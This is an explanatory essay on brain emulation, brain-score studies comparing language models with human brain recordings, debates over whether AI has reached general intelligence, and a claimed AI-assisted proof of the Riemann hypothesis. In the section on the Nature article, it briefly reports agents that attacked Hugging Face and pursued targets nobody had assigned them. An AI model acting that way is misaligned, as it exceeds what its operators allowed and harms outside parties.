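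A human brain is a far larger job. In 2024 a team from Google and Harvard published images of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which filled 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain would take about two billion terabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate of one billion was quite close.

A large brain simulation is not necessarily an emulation. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It ran more slowly than a real brain. More importantly, nobody has mapped an entire mouse cortex, so the team filled in the connections using averages and statistical rules. The simulation may be very useful for studying how activity spreads, but it does not copy any particular mouse's cortex.

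The 2025 *State of Brain Emulation Report* divides brain emulation into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building models that run. Researchers have made progress on all three but have not combined them into a convincing emulation of any animal.

### The fly that walked

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, who runs the San Francisco company Eon Systems, claimed in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) to have created "a real uploaded animal". He described a model of the FlyWire brain that controlled a simulated fly's body. A video of the simulated fly walking and grooming itself had already spread widely online.

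The fly brain model used the map of connections, the number of synapses in each connection, and which neurons excite or inhibit others. Each neuron followed a simple rule called leaky integrate-and-fire: incoming spikes raise or lower a voltage that gradually leaks away, and the neuron fires if the voltage gets high enough. Simulating one such neuron takes perhaps 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, so the whole fly brain needs around a billion FLOP/s, far less than a laptop provides. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that computers could already simulate a fly's brain, but the map wasn't available until 16 years later.

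Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues published the brain model in *Nature* in 2024, before Eon gave it a body. When they activated its neurons for tasting sugar or water, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding, according to a passage quoted by Futurism. So the wiring alone contains a lot of the information needed for some simple behaviour.

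Andregg admitted that the map lacks the motor neurons that control the body, so his team had to connect the brain to the legs another way. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts and trained the networks to imitate a walking fly. Andregg's announcement doesn't mention this. If that training produced the walk, the walk is poor evidence that the brain model works like a fly's brain.

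To test this kind of evidence, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a simulation of the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs, to a simulated fly's body. They then used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The result, which they named the "digital sphinx", could walk.

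Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that even a random network might produce a walking fly if researchers connected it to the body in the same way. Eon could rebut this by scrambling the connections and showing that the simulated fly then behaves much less like a real one. Shiu himself said the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin.

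Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without saying what the percentage measured. A model could choose correctly between walking and grooming nine times out of ten and still be very unlike a fly. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, asked for agreed definitions and tests of success. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggested testing for a pattern of activity that moves around a ring of neurons in a real fly's brain and tracks which way the fly is facing. Eon's fly would fail a simpler test of whether it can form long-term memories. Andregg himself says it can't, because its connections never change.

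The sharpest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, said he had advised the company not to claim it had uploaded a fly unless it had "damn good evidence". Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment.

Eon wants to emulate a mouse's brain within two years, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a model with individual spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which one H100 can provide. It would also need about 8 terabytes of memory, more than one H100 has. Eon could rent that hardware today, but nobody has yet completely mapped a mouse's brain.

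## Whether language models work like the brain

Eon is trying to copy a brain neuron by neuron. Language model developers have never tried to copy one, and the units in their networks only loosely resemble real neurons. Yet neuroscientists have found that a language model's internal activity can predict some of a person's brain activity when both are given the same text. Some of them concluded that the two process language in much the same way. If so, language models resemble the brain in how they work as well as in what they can do.

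### How researchers compute a brain score

1. People read or listen to a text while a machine records their brain activity. Most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels, typically once every two seconds. Others use electrodes that surgeons have placed on the brains of patients with epilepsy.
2. Researchers give a language model the same text and copy out the activity of one of its layers, the stages through which a network passes its input.
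3. For most of the text, a linear regression finds the weighted sum of the model's numbers that best matches the activity of each voxel.
4. The researchers use the same weights to predict the activity for text they held back, and correlate the predictions with the real recordings.
5. They divide this correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation that any model could achieve with such noisy data. The result is the brain score.

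Take one voxel and four held-back sentences. Its real activity is 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the regression predicted 2, 2, 3 and 3. Both sets of numbers average 2.5, so the correlation is

r = [(−1.5)(−0.5) + (0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.5)(0.5) + (1.5)(0.5)] / √(5 × 1) ≈ 0.45

If the noise ceiling is 0.6, the brain score is 0.45/0.6, or about 0.75.

Real correlations are usually much lower. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.213 for Meta's LLaMA-2 and English listeners. Dividing this by the ceiling of 0.251 gives a high score of 0.85, even though the correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the recordings (0.213² ≈ 0.045). Most of the rest is noise or activity that differs from one listener to the next.

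### The studies that started the claim

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of recordings of brain activity. Ten people had read short passages in a scanner, five patients with electrodes had read 52 sentences, and five people had listened to eight stories. The best model, GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, accounted for 100% of the explainable variation in one of the sets. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the recordings better, which the team took as evidence that the brain, too, understands language by predicting it. Even untrained networks with random weights matched the recordings surprisingly well, and the team suggested that the design of these networks might itself be brain-like.

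Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported similar conclusions in 2022. Nine patients with electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast. Some of their brain activity before each word began contained information about that word, as if the brain had already guessed it. Fifty other people tried to guess each next word of the podcast, and how predictable the words were for them had a correlation of 0.79 with how predictable they were for GPT-2.

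Goldstein's team also compared GPT-2 with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" has the same numbers whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. GPT-2's numbers, which change with the context, predicted brain activity at more electrodes than GloVe's did, though GloVe's still predicted it at a large number of them.

### Shuffled sentences and simple features

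In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. They found a mistake in how that team had chosen its test sentences. It had picked them at random, so the regression could learn from three sentences of a passage and then predict the recording for the fourth. Brain recordings change slowly, so sentences close together produce similar recordings whatever they are about.

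To see how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no information about words. It gives similar numbers to moments close together in the same passage and unrelated numbers to moments in different passages. With shuffled sentences, it did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis, found that a baseline of this kind explained about 100 times as much variation in brain activity as GPT2-XL when people listened to stories.

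The baseline is useless when researchers hold back whole passages, and GPT2-XL's score also falls, though not to zero. Hadidi and colleagues then tested how much of GPT2-XL's remaining score simpler features could explain. They used the position of a word or sentence in the text and the number of words in each recording, and added GloVe for the passages.

| Recordings | Share of GPT2-XL's success that the wordless baseline explains (shuffled) | Share that the simple features explain (not shuffled) |
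| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved the predictions in only about 3% of voxels and 5% of electrodes. Position and word count explained over 98% of the untrained network's success, so these recordings are no evidence that its design is brain-like. Better next-word prediction no longer correlated with a higher brain score unless the comparison included the fixed word lists.

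This seriously weakens the 2021 study but matters less for the field. *Open reviews* (2025), a response to an earlier draft, describes the error as specific to one line of papers, and Hadidi and colleagues found it in only one of 28 studies that used other recordings. A feature that tracks position may also be a proxy for real understanding, because activity in language areas tends to rise through a sentence as the reader works out what it means.

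Studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that predict words better have higher brain scores. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that scores rose with size among models with 82 million to 70 billion weights. This remained true when the researchers reduced every model's activity to the same number of dimensions, so the larger models did not score higher just because they gave the regression more numbers. The link between a model's ability and its brain score is probably real, but it still needs explaining.

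### Is the brain predicting words, too?

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer a reason why language models could fit brain data even if the brain does not predict anything. A network has to pick up grammar, topic and meaning to predict words well, and a brain needs them too for almost anything it does with language.

They recorded the brain activity of five people listening to about five hours of podcasts and tested 97 sets of internal activity from various language programs. How well each set predicted the next word had a correlation of 0.85 with how well it predicted brain activity, which confirmed the earlier finding. How well each set predicted the other 96, a measure of its general usefulness, had a correlation of 0.86 with how well it predicted brain activity. They also measured how well each set predicted the internal activity of a program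 that translates English into German, and found a correlation of 0.78. The 0.85 correlation therefore doesn't show that brains work by predicting words, any more than the 0.78 correlation shows that the listeners, none of whom spoke fluent German, followed the podcasts by translating them into German.

A test within a single model supported the same conclusion. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and the last ones predict the next word best. The ninth layer matched brain activity best, and adding the twelfth did not improve the match anywhere in the cortex. If some part of the brain represented a prediction of the next word, adding the twelfth layer should have improved the match there.

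The brain might predict ideas rather than exact words, which Antonello and Huth find plausible but too vague to test. They also doubt that the activity Goldstein's team found before each word shows prediction. Neighbouring words are related, so a brain that was only processing the last few words would still hold some information about the next one. They don't deny that the brain predicts, and other evidence suggests that it does, such as the distinctive electrical response to an unexpected word. They object to using brain scores as proof, and it seems right to treat the scores as no evidence either way.

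### Layers, languages and stricter tests

If a model and a brain processed language in the same stages, the model's early layers should best match brain areas that handle sound, and its later layers should best match areas that follow the story. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for this in brain recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The models predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages, but the pattern barely changed from layer to layer. Representations of words that took account of context did not consistently predict activity better than representations that stayed the same in every context. How well each layer predicted brain activity also did not track how well it predicted words.

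*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* did find that the order of the layers in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 matched the order of activity over time in Broca's area, a region important for language. Both results could be correct, because this study measured electrical activity, which can reveal changes within a fraction of a second. An fMRI scanner that takes an image every two seconds would blur those changes together.

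Guo and colleagues used the same *Little Prince* recordings to ask why a model matches some listeners better than others. These are some of their brain scores:

| Model | Main training language | English listeners | Mandarin listeners | French listeners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | English | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2 | English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
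| XLM-R | Many languages | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 have the same size and design, so the difference between them probably comes from their training data. This would fit the idea that a brain score partly measures how well a model handles the language. Oddly, though, GPT-2 reached 0.35 for Mandarin, a language it was not meant to handle. Some of that score may come from features such as timing that have little to do with understanding. The study covers only three languages, each recorded at a different institution, so the scanners may account for some of the differences.

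*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result. To pass, a model had to beat several controls, including scrambled and time-shifted versions of its own activity, and reproduce the pattern of similarities between one brain and another. Removing a particular ability from the model also had to worsen the corresponding predictions, and the results had to approach the level of agreement between brains. None of the 146 final comparisons passed, and the controls could explain every apparent success.

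Almost anything could fail a test this strict, so Jia checked whether a brain would pass part of it. Recordings from repeated sessions in one dataset passed the test of similar patterns, but recordings from different people listening to a podcast did not. A model's failure on that test with the podcast data is therefore weak evidence that it works differently from the brain. Only 35 of the models' 414 basic predictions correlated positively with the recordings, which is surprisingly few given how often other teams have succeeded. Jia's standards are sensible, but the result may be partly due to weak basic predictions.

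### Changing the model to see what happens

A correlation can't show whether the brain-like part of a model does anything useful, so Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to remove that part. They further trained three small language models on a chapter of *Harry Potter* or on spoken stories, along with brain recordings of people reading the same text. The training rewarded each model for predicting words and penalised it for containing information that predicted the recordings. Control models were trained the same way, but with the recordings in the wrong order so that they no longer matched the text.

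The two groups still predicted words in those texts about equally well. But on more than 200 language tasks, the models that had lost their resemblance to the brain did worse overall, especially on grammar and meaning. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama and weaker for GPT-2, where one result narrowly missed statistical significance and another was inconsistent. Models that Merlin and Toneva trained to resemble the brain more closely did better than the controls, though not always better than the original models.

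This experiment is the best evidence that the resemblance matters. The tasks mostly tested whether a simple program could read facts about language, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activity. Brain recordings contain some of the same facts, so removing whatever predicts the recordings from a model probably removes some of those facts too. The experiment shows that models and brains share useful information. It also shows that a model can lose much of the resemblance and still predict words equally well, which is some evidence against the idea that predicting words makes a model brain-like.

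In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed parts of language models. People and 17 models completed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The study focused on attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens a model uses when it processes the current one. A large model has thousands of them. The researchers ranked the heads twice, once by how closely their activity resembled the people's brain waves and once by how much they contributed to the right answer. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02.

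Removing the most important heads lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than removing random heads did. For the most brain-like heads, the largest difference was 13 points, and reaching it took twice as many removals. Some of the brain-like heads focused on the odd symbol out, where people also looked, yet the models usually did better without them than without a random selection. So a model can attend to the same things as a person but solve the puzzle using other parts of the network. However, completing patterns is different from following a story, and an average of many people's brain waves gives only a crude picture of what any of them was thinking.

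### How children and models learn

Even a model that processed language exactly as an adult does would have learned it from far more words. A child hears perhaps 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

Many linguists have argued that children hear too little language to learn grammar from it alone and must be born knowing some of it. The review *Brain-AI convergence* reports that recent work challenges this view, because experience can teach language skills once thought unlearnable. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tested this by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text. The winners did better on its tests of grammar and understanding than some models trained on trillions of words, although they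 went over their text many times. The number of words a child hears therefore seems to be enough for learning much of grammar, but not for acquiring the factual knowledge of a large model. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported in 2024 that models with this much training also predict brain activity well, but they used shuffled sentences, so the result needs replication.

Children also learn from more than words. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one small child had worn. When they gave it a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time. An ordinary network can thus learn some words from recordings of what a child sees and hears, but a child can also handle objects and ask for them.

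Live interaction also seems to help babies learn language, whereas language models learn almost entirely from recorded material. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers play with nine-month-old American babies for 12 sessions. The babies learned to tell apart Mandarin sounds that English does not use. The researchers detected no learning in babies who got the same material from a screen or a loudspeaker.

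People keep learning all their lives and can remember a single event for decades, whereas a model's weights usually stop changing once its developers release it. The developers can train it again, but new training tends to damage what a network has already learned. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to a number, then lost that ability while learning to add two. The brain seems to avoid the problem by storing new events quickly in a region called the hippocampus and passing them on to the cortex gradually, partly during sleep.

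Within a single conversation, a model has a better memory than a person. It can refer back to the exact wording of a long document, whereas people forget the wording of a sentence within seconds of hearing it and keep only its meaning, as Jacqueline Sachs showed in 1967. Models and brains also seem to learn differently. Training calculates how much each of a network's weights contributed to an error. Nobody has shown that brains do this for their own connections, though some neuroscientists have proposed ways they might do something similar.

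None of this proves that a trained model uses language differently from people. After surgery in 1953 removed most of his hippocampus, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation. A system can therefore understand a sentence as people do without being able to learn from the previous day's events.

### What similar representations imply

A language model can get a high brain score, meaning that its activity predicts a person's brain activity well, even if it processes language differently. People and models both have to keep track of the words, grammar and topic of a text, so some of their activity will match however they do it. Similarly, if one person works out 17 × 24 on an abacus and another uses a calculator, the 408 on the calculator's display is enough to predict the final position of every bead, though the two devices reached the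 answer by different steps.

The match can still be useful. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used GPT2-XL to choose new sentences that should produce strong or weak responses in the brain's language areas. In new volunteers, the sentences chosen for strong responses raised the response by about 86% compared with ordinary sentences, and those chosen for weak responses almost eliminated it. The model must have something in common with the brain for this to work, but it only needed to contain the right information, which it could have arrived at differently from the brain.

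Evidence that language models and brains share a mechanism would have to concern the steps between input and output. For example, damage to certain areas of the brain leaves some people able to understand "the boy ate the apple" but unsure who did the chasing in "the boy that the girl chased was tall". Researchers could test whether a model makes the same mistakes when its most brain-like parts are disabled, but not when other parts are. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* found that models match the brain poorly on how word order affects a sentence's meaning, which gives some reason to doubt that a model would pass this test. A model that failed could still equal a person's performance by other means.

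## Whether human-level intelligence has already arrived

Some researchers think AI already performs as well as people, and that it doesn't matter how differently a model and a brain achieve this. The most careful case for this view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which *Nature* published in February. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin a computer scientist, Leon Bergen a linguist and David Danks a philosopher who also works on data science. They concluded that the language models of the time were generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

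### The argument in *Nature*

They start from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Their argument, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes at length, then runs roughly as follows:

1. There is no exact line between having general intelligence and lacking it, but there are clear cases. People have it. A pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at sums.
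2. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We judge from what they say and which problems they can solve.
3. The same evidence should count for machines, and we shouldn't demand more of a machine than of a person.
4. Current models supply as much of this evidence as most people do, and often more.
5. So we should conclude that they are generally intelligent too.

This argument is an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to diagnose a disease from its symptoms. Its strength depends on how weak the competing explanations are.

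Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes three tiers of evidence. The first, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert level, requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his colleagues thought models had reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because hardly any human being has reached it.

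They also answer a series of objections:

| Objection | Their answer |
| --- | --- |
| Models confidently state things that are false | So do people, who have false memories and biases |
| Models have no internal picture of the world | Having one only takes the ability to say what would happen if things were different |
| Models have no body | People would call an alien intelligent if it only ever spoke to them by radio |
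| Models don't set their own goals | An oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent |
| Models need far more data than a child does | A chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a year |

The answer about falsehoods is fair, though a philosophy professor usually knows which subjects she is shaky on, and a model is much worse at this. The answer about chess works if intelligence means what a system can do now, but it won't persuade anyone who, like François Chollet, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

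Two philosophers who commented at Daily Nous found weaknesses in the others. Will Conner thinks it quite plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, and he objects that the article denies this without giving an argument. The article's position has since become easier to defend, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July went after targets nobody had assigned them. That makes it harder to say that models never pursue goals of their own.

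Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, yet calls it anthropocentric bias to count the tasks humans do with their bodies. The article anticipates this objection by citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. But Hawking could walk when he was young, and he knew what kitchens were like. Making breakfast in a stranger's kitchen takes a good deal of thought as well as arms, and it isn't obvious that AI systems lack only the arms.

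### Two black boxes or one?

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply later published in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that the original article treats people and models as comparable black boxes and judges both by their output. He thinks only the human mind is a black box. We don't fully understand how minds produce intelligent behaviour, and we can't explain that behaviour without referring to intelligence. We can explain a language model's behaviour without it, he says, because people built these models and know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of tokens, so we don't need to add that a model understands anything. To establish that a machine was intelligent, someone would have to find behaviour that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

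No machine could meet this requirement, because its program and weights account for whatever it does. By the same rule, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. "Optimising token prediction" describes how developers train a model. It explains little about how the model answers a question, just as natural selection explains little about how a person solves a crossword. Bergen says of the people who make these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

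Still, Vannacci is right that we know something about models that we don't know about strangers, namely that developers trained them on an enormous amount of human writing. Imitation is therefore a serious alternative explanation when a model talks like a person, much more so than when a person does. This is a reason to care more about how models handle new problems than about how well they chat.

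The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related objection at Daily Nous. He imagines a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its replies there would behave perfectly but have no intelligence, he argues, so intelligence can't consist in behaviour. Nobody could build the table. If a conversation is 1,000 characters long and each character is one of 30, there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin thinks this is irrelevant because his point is conceptual.

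Maudlin is right about the concept of intelligence. But Chen and his colleagues need only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, and a table that can't exist does little to undermine that evidence. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

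His other argument is better. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell you that an apple grew on a tree. If you knew that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit, you would reasonably want more than a glance. He thinks it is just as reasonable to be more suspicious of a computer than of a person, and he is right. But you could also bite the apple to check, and the tests that researchers have given these models are attempts at that kind of check.

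### Passing for human

In March 2025 Cameron Jones and a colleague at the University of California San Diego ran the version of the Turing test that the *Nature* article cites. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the program was GPT-4.5, judges mistook it for the person 73% of the time and were right 27% of the time. Turing had predicted that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time.

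GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who knew a lot about internet culture. Without those instructions, it won 36% of the time. ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns people's statements into questions, won 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, a far more capable model. A short conversation evidently measures how well a program avoids seeming like a chatbot. That is a real but modest skill, and the *Nature* article sensibly puts it in the lowest tier.

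### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang named no test that would support their September declarations about AGI. Information Age noted that Huang's company is a major partner of OpenAI. The AGI Society tried to fill this gap a week after Astra's release by comparing the public evidence about the model with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years.

The many proposed tests of human-level intelligence measure very different things. The Lovelace test asks whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested sending a robot into an unfamiliar house to make coffee. Another test would have a robot enrol at a university, and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed testing whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do. The society had to rely on evidence about earlier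 GPT models for the Turing and Lovelace tests. It found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer; and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Each percentage depends on how hard the questions are, so these scores don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer. To judge that, you would need to know how people do on the same tasks.

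The society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the solution, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. If one program proves theorems, another drives a car and a third folds laundry, it doesn't follow that any of them is general.

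### Games without instructions

Brockman was proudest of Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of tests that Chollet began. The test puts a model into a series of small, unfamiliar worlds without instructions in words. The model has to find out what it can do there, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. This makes ARC-AGI-3 a good test of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new kinds of problems.

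Astra scored 62.7% with the setup that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The first score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals, since only OpenAI's models benefit from that adapter. The second seems fairer for a comparison with people, because they can remember their reasoning between moves. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

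Brockman announced that the test was "saturated", meaning that it had become too easy to be useful. ARC Prize agreed that Astra was meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation wants to measure progress towards machines that learn new skills efficiently, and it doesn't think a perfect score would prove general intelligence. Toby Walsh said this is because the test covers one part of intelligence and leaves out many others. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the intelligence it refers to is general.

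### Ten abilities and ten tasks

One response is to test many abilities and add up the results. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and a large group of colleagues published in October 2025, uses a theory of human intelligence that psychologists have developed over decades. It gives equal weight to ten abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
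- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving memories accurately
- seeing
- hearing
- speed

"A Definition of AGI" (2025) rates AI systems on a scale on which a well-educated adult would score 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new memories, because it learned nothing lasting from its conversations.

A total like this is informative, but it hides how much a single gap matters. Henry Molaison, the patient who could form almost no new memories, would have lost most of one tenth of the score and could still have reached about 90%, yet he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. Few of us would say he lacked general intelligence, though nobody would have hired him as an accountant. People will treat memory as essential if they think AGI means the ability to hold down a job, but not if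 they think it means the ability to reason.

For their bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten substantially different tasks and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence that an AI's intelligence was general. Some of the tasks sound ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film, writing a legal brief without inventing any cases, or learning a new video game in a few hours. Another is converting proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. The hardest are writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery good enough for a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. Marcus cited the list again in his reply to Huang.

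A machine that could do eight of the ten tasks at the required standard would be extraordinary, so the list suits a bet with an optimist. But it is a poor test of human-level intelligence, because nobody who has ever lived could pass it. Chen and his colleagues complain about exactly this double standard.

### Is there a general factor?

Psychologists mean something more specific by general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, which he called *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. In people, one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in test scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests.

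With just two tests, the calculation is simple. If r is the correlation between them, the share of the variation that a single factor can explain is

(1 + r)/2

Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the share at 66%. For comparison, with only two tests, one factor explains 90% of the variation if their correlation is 0.8, and 50%, the minimum, if they are unrelated.

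By this measure, models have more general intelligence than people do, but there are several reasons to discount this result. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which by itself produces high correlations between test scores. Companies also train their models on much the same text. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" because the scores seemed to reflect mostly what models had already learned rather than how they cope with something new.

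The pattern may also be weakening. Krakauer found that the factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024. The newer group included reasoning models, which are much better at long chains of mathematics but have not improved as much at recalling facts. That group had only four models, however, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm anything.

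Even a very strong factor wouldn't show that a machine had reached the human level. In a class of five-year-olds, the children who did well on one test would also do well on the others, but none of them would perform at an adult level. The factor matters because it shows how far one ability can be trusted as a sign of the rest, and by the end of November a great many people were relying on a single ability in this way.

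### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said in a four-page note on his website that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it had become the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, which only 1 and the number itself divide evenly. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. There are 78,498 below a million, for example, and the formula gives about 78,628, so it is out by 130. Riemann connected these errors to the zeta function:

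ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which has two parts and corresponds to a point on a flat map. Mathematicians can extend the function to points where the sum itself doesn't work. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others lie on one vertical line, where the first part of s is exactly ½. If so, the error in estimating the number of primes up to x grows hardly any faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. Computers had confirmed that trillions of these points are on the line, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but they can't check infinitely many.

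Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem from 6 October to 16 November. They built on a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. In outline, Stepanov's method is this:

1. You want to show that some equation has few solutions.
2. You construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and is zero there m times over.
3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting the repeats.
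4. So the equation has at most d/m solutions.

If the degree is 1,000 and each zero counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians use calculus to get the repeats, but you can't differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge says that he saw how to combine two ideas in a toy version of the problem, and then steered the work towards a real setting that resembled it. Instead of repeated zeros, they used a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each replacing one more repeat. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links. Alpöge writes that this suggestion alone would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and that there were dozens of such moments. He says that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He has little mastery of one of the main fields the argument uses, and he warns that his summary of Claude's parts "might make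 zero sense".

A person chose the problem and the approach, and Claude found many of the decisive steps. It is hard to say how far Claude would have got with someone else or alone. The main evidence about who did what is Alpöge's note, and he works for the company that sells Claude.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones, so readers don't have to take his word that it is correct. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

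Lean might still have had a bug that let a bad step through, or the code might have proved something other than the Riemann hypothesis. On 21 November, two organisations behind the language and its library of mathematics, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, announced that they had ruled out both. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. The groups also certified that the statement was the right one. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of a file is the intended problem.

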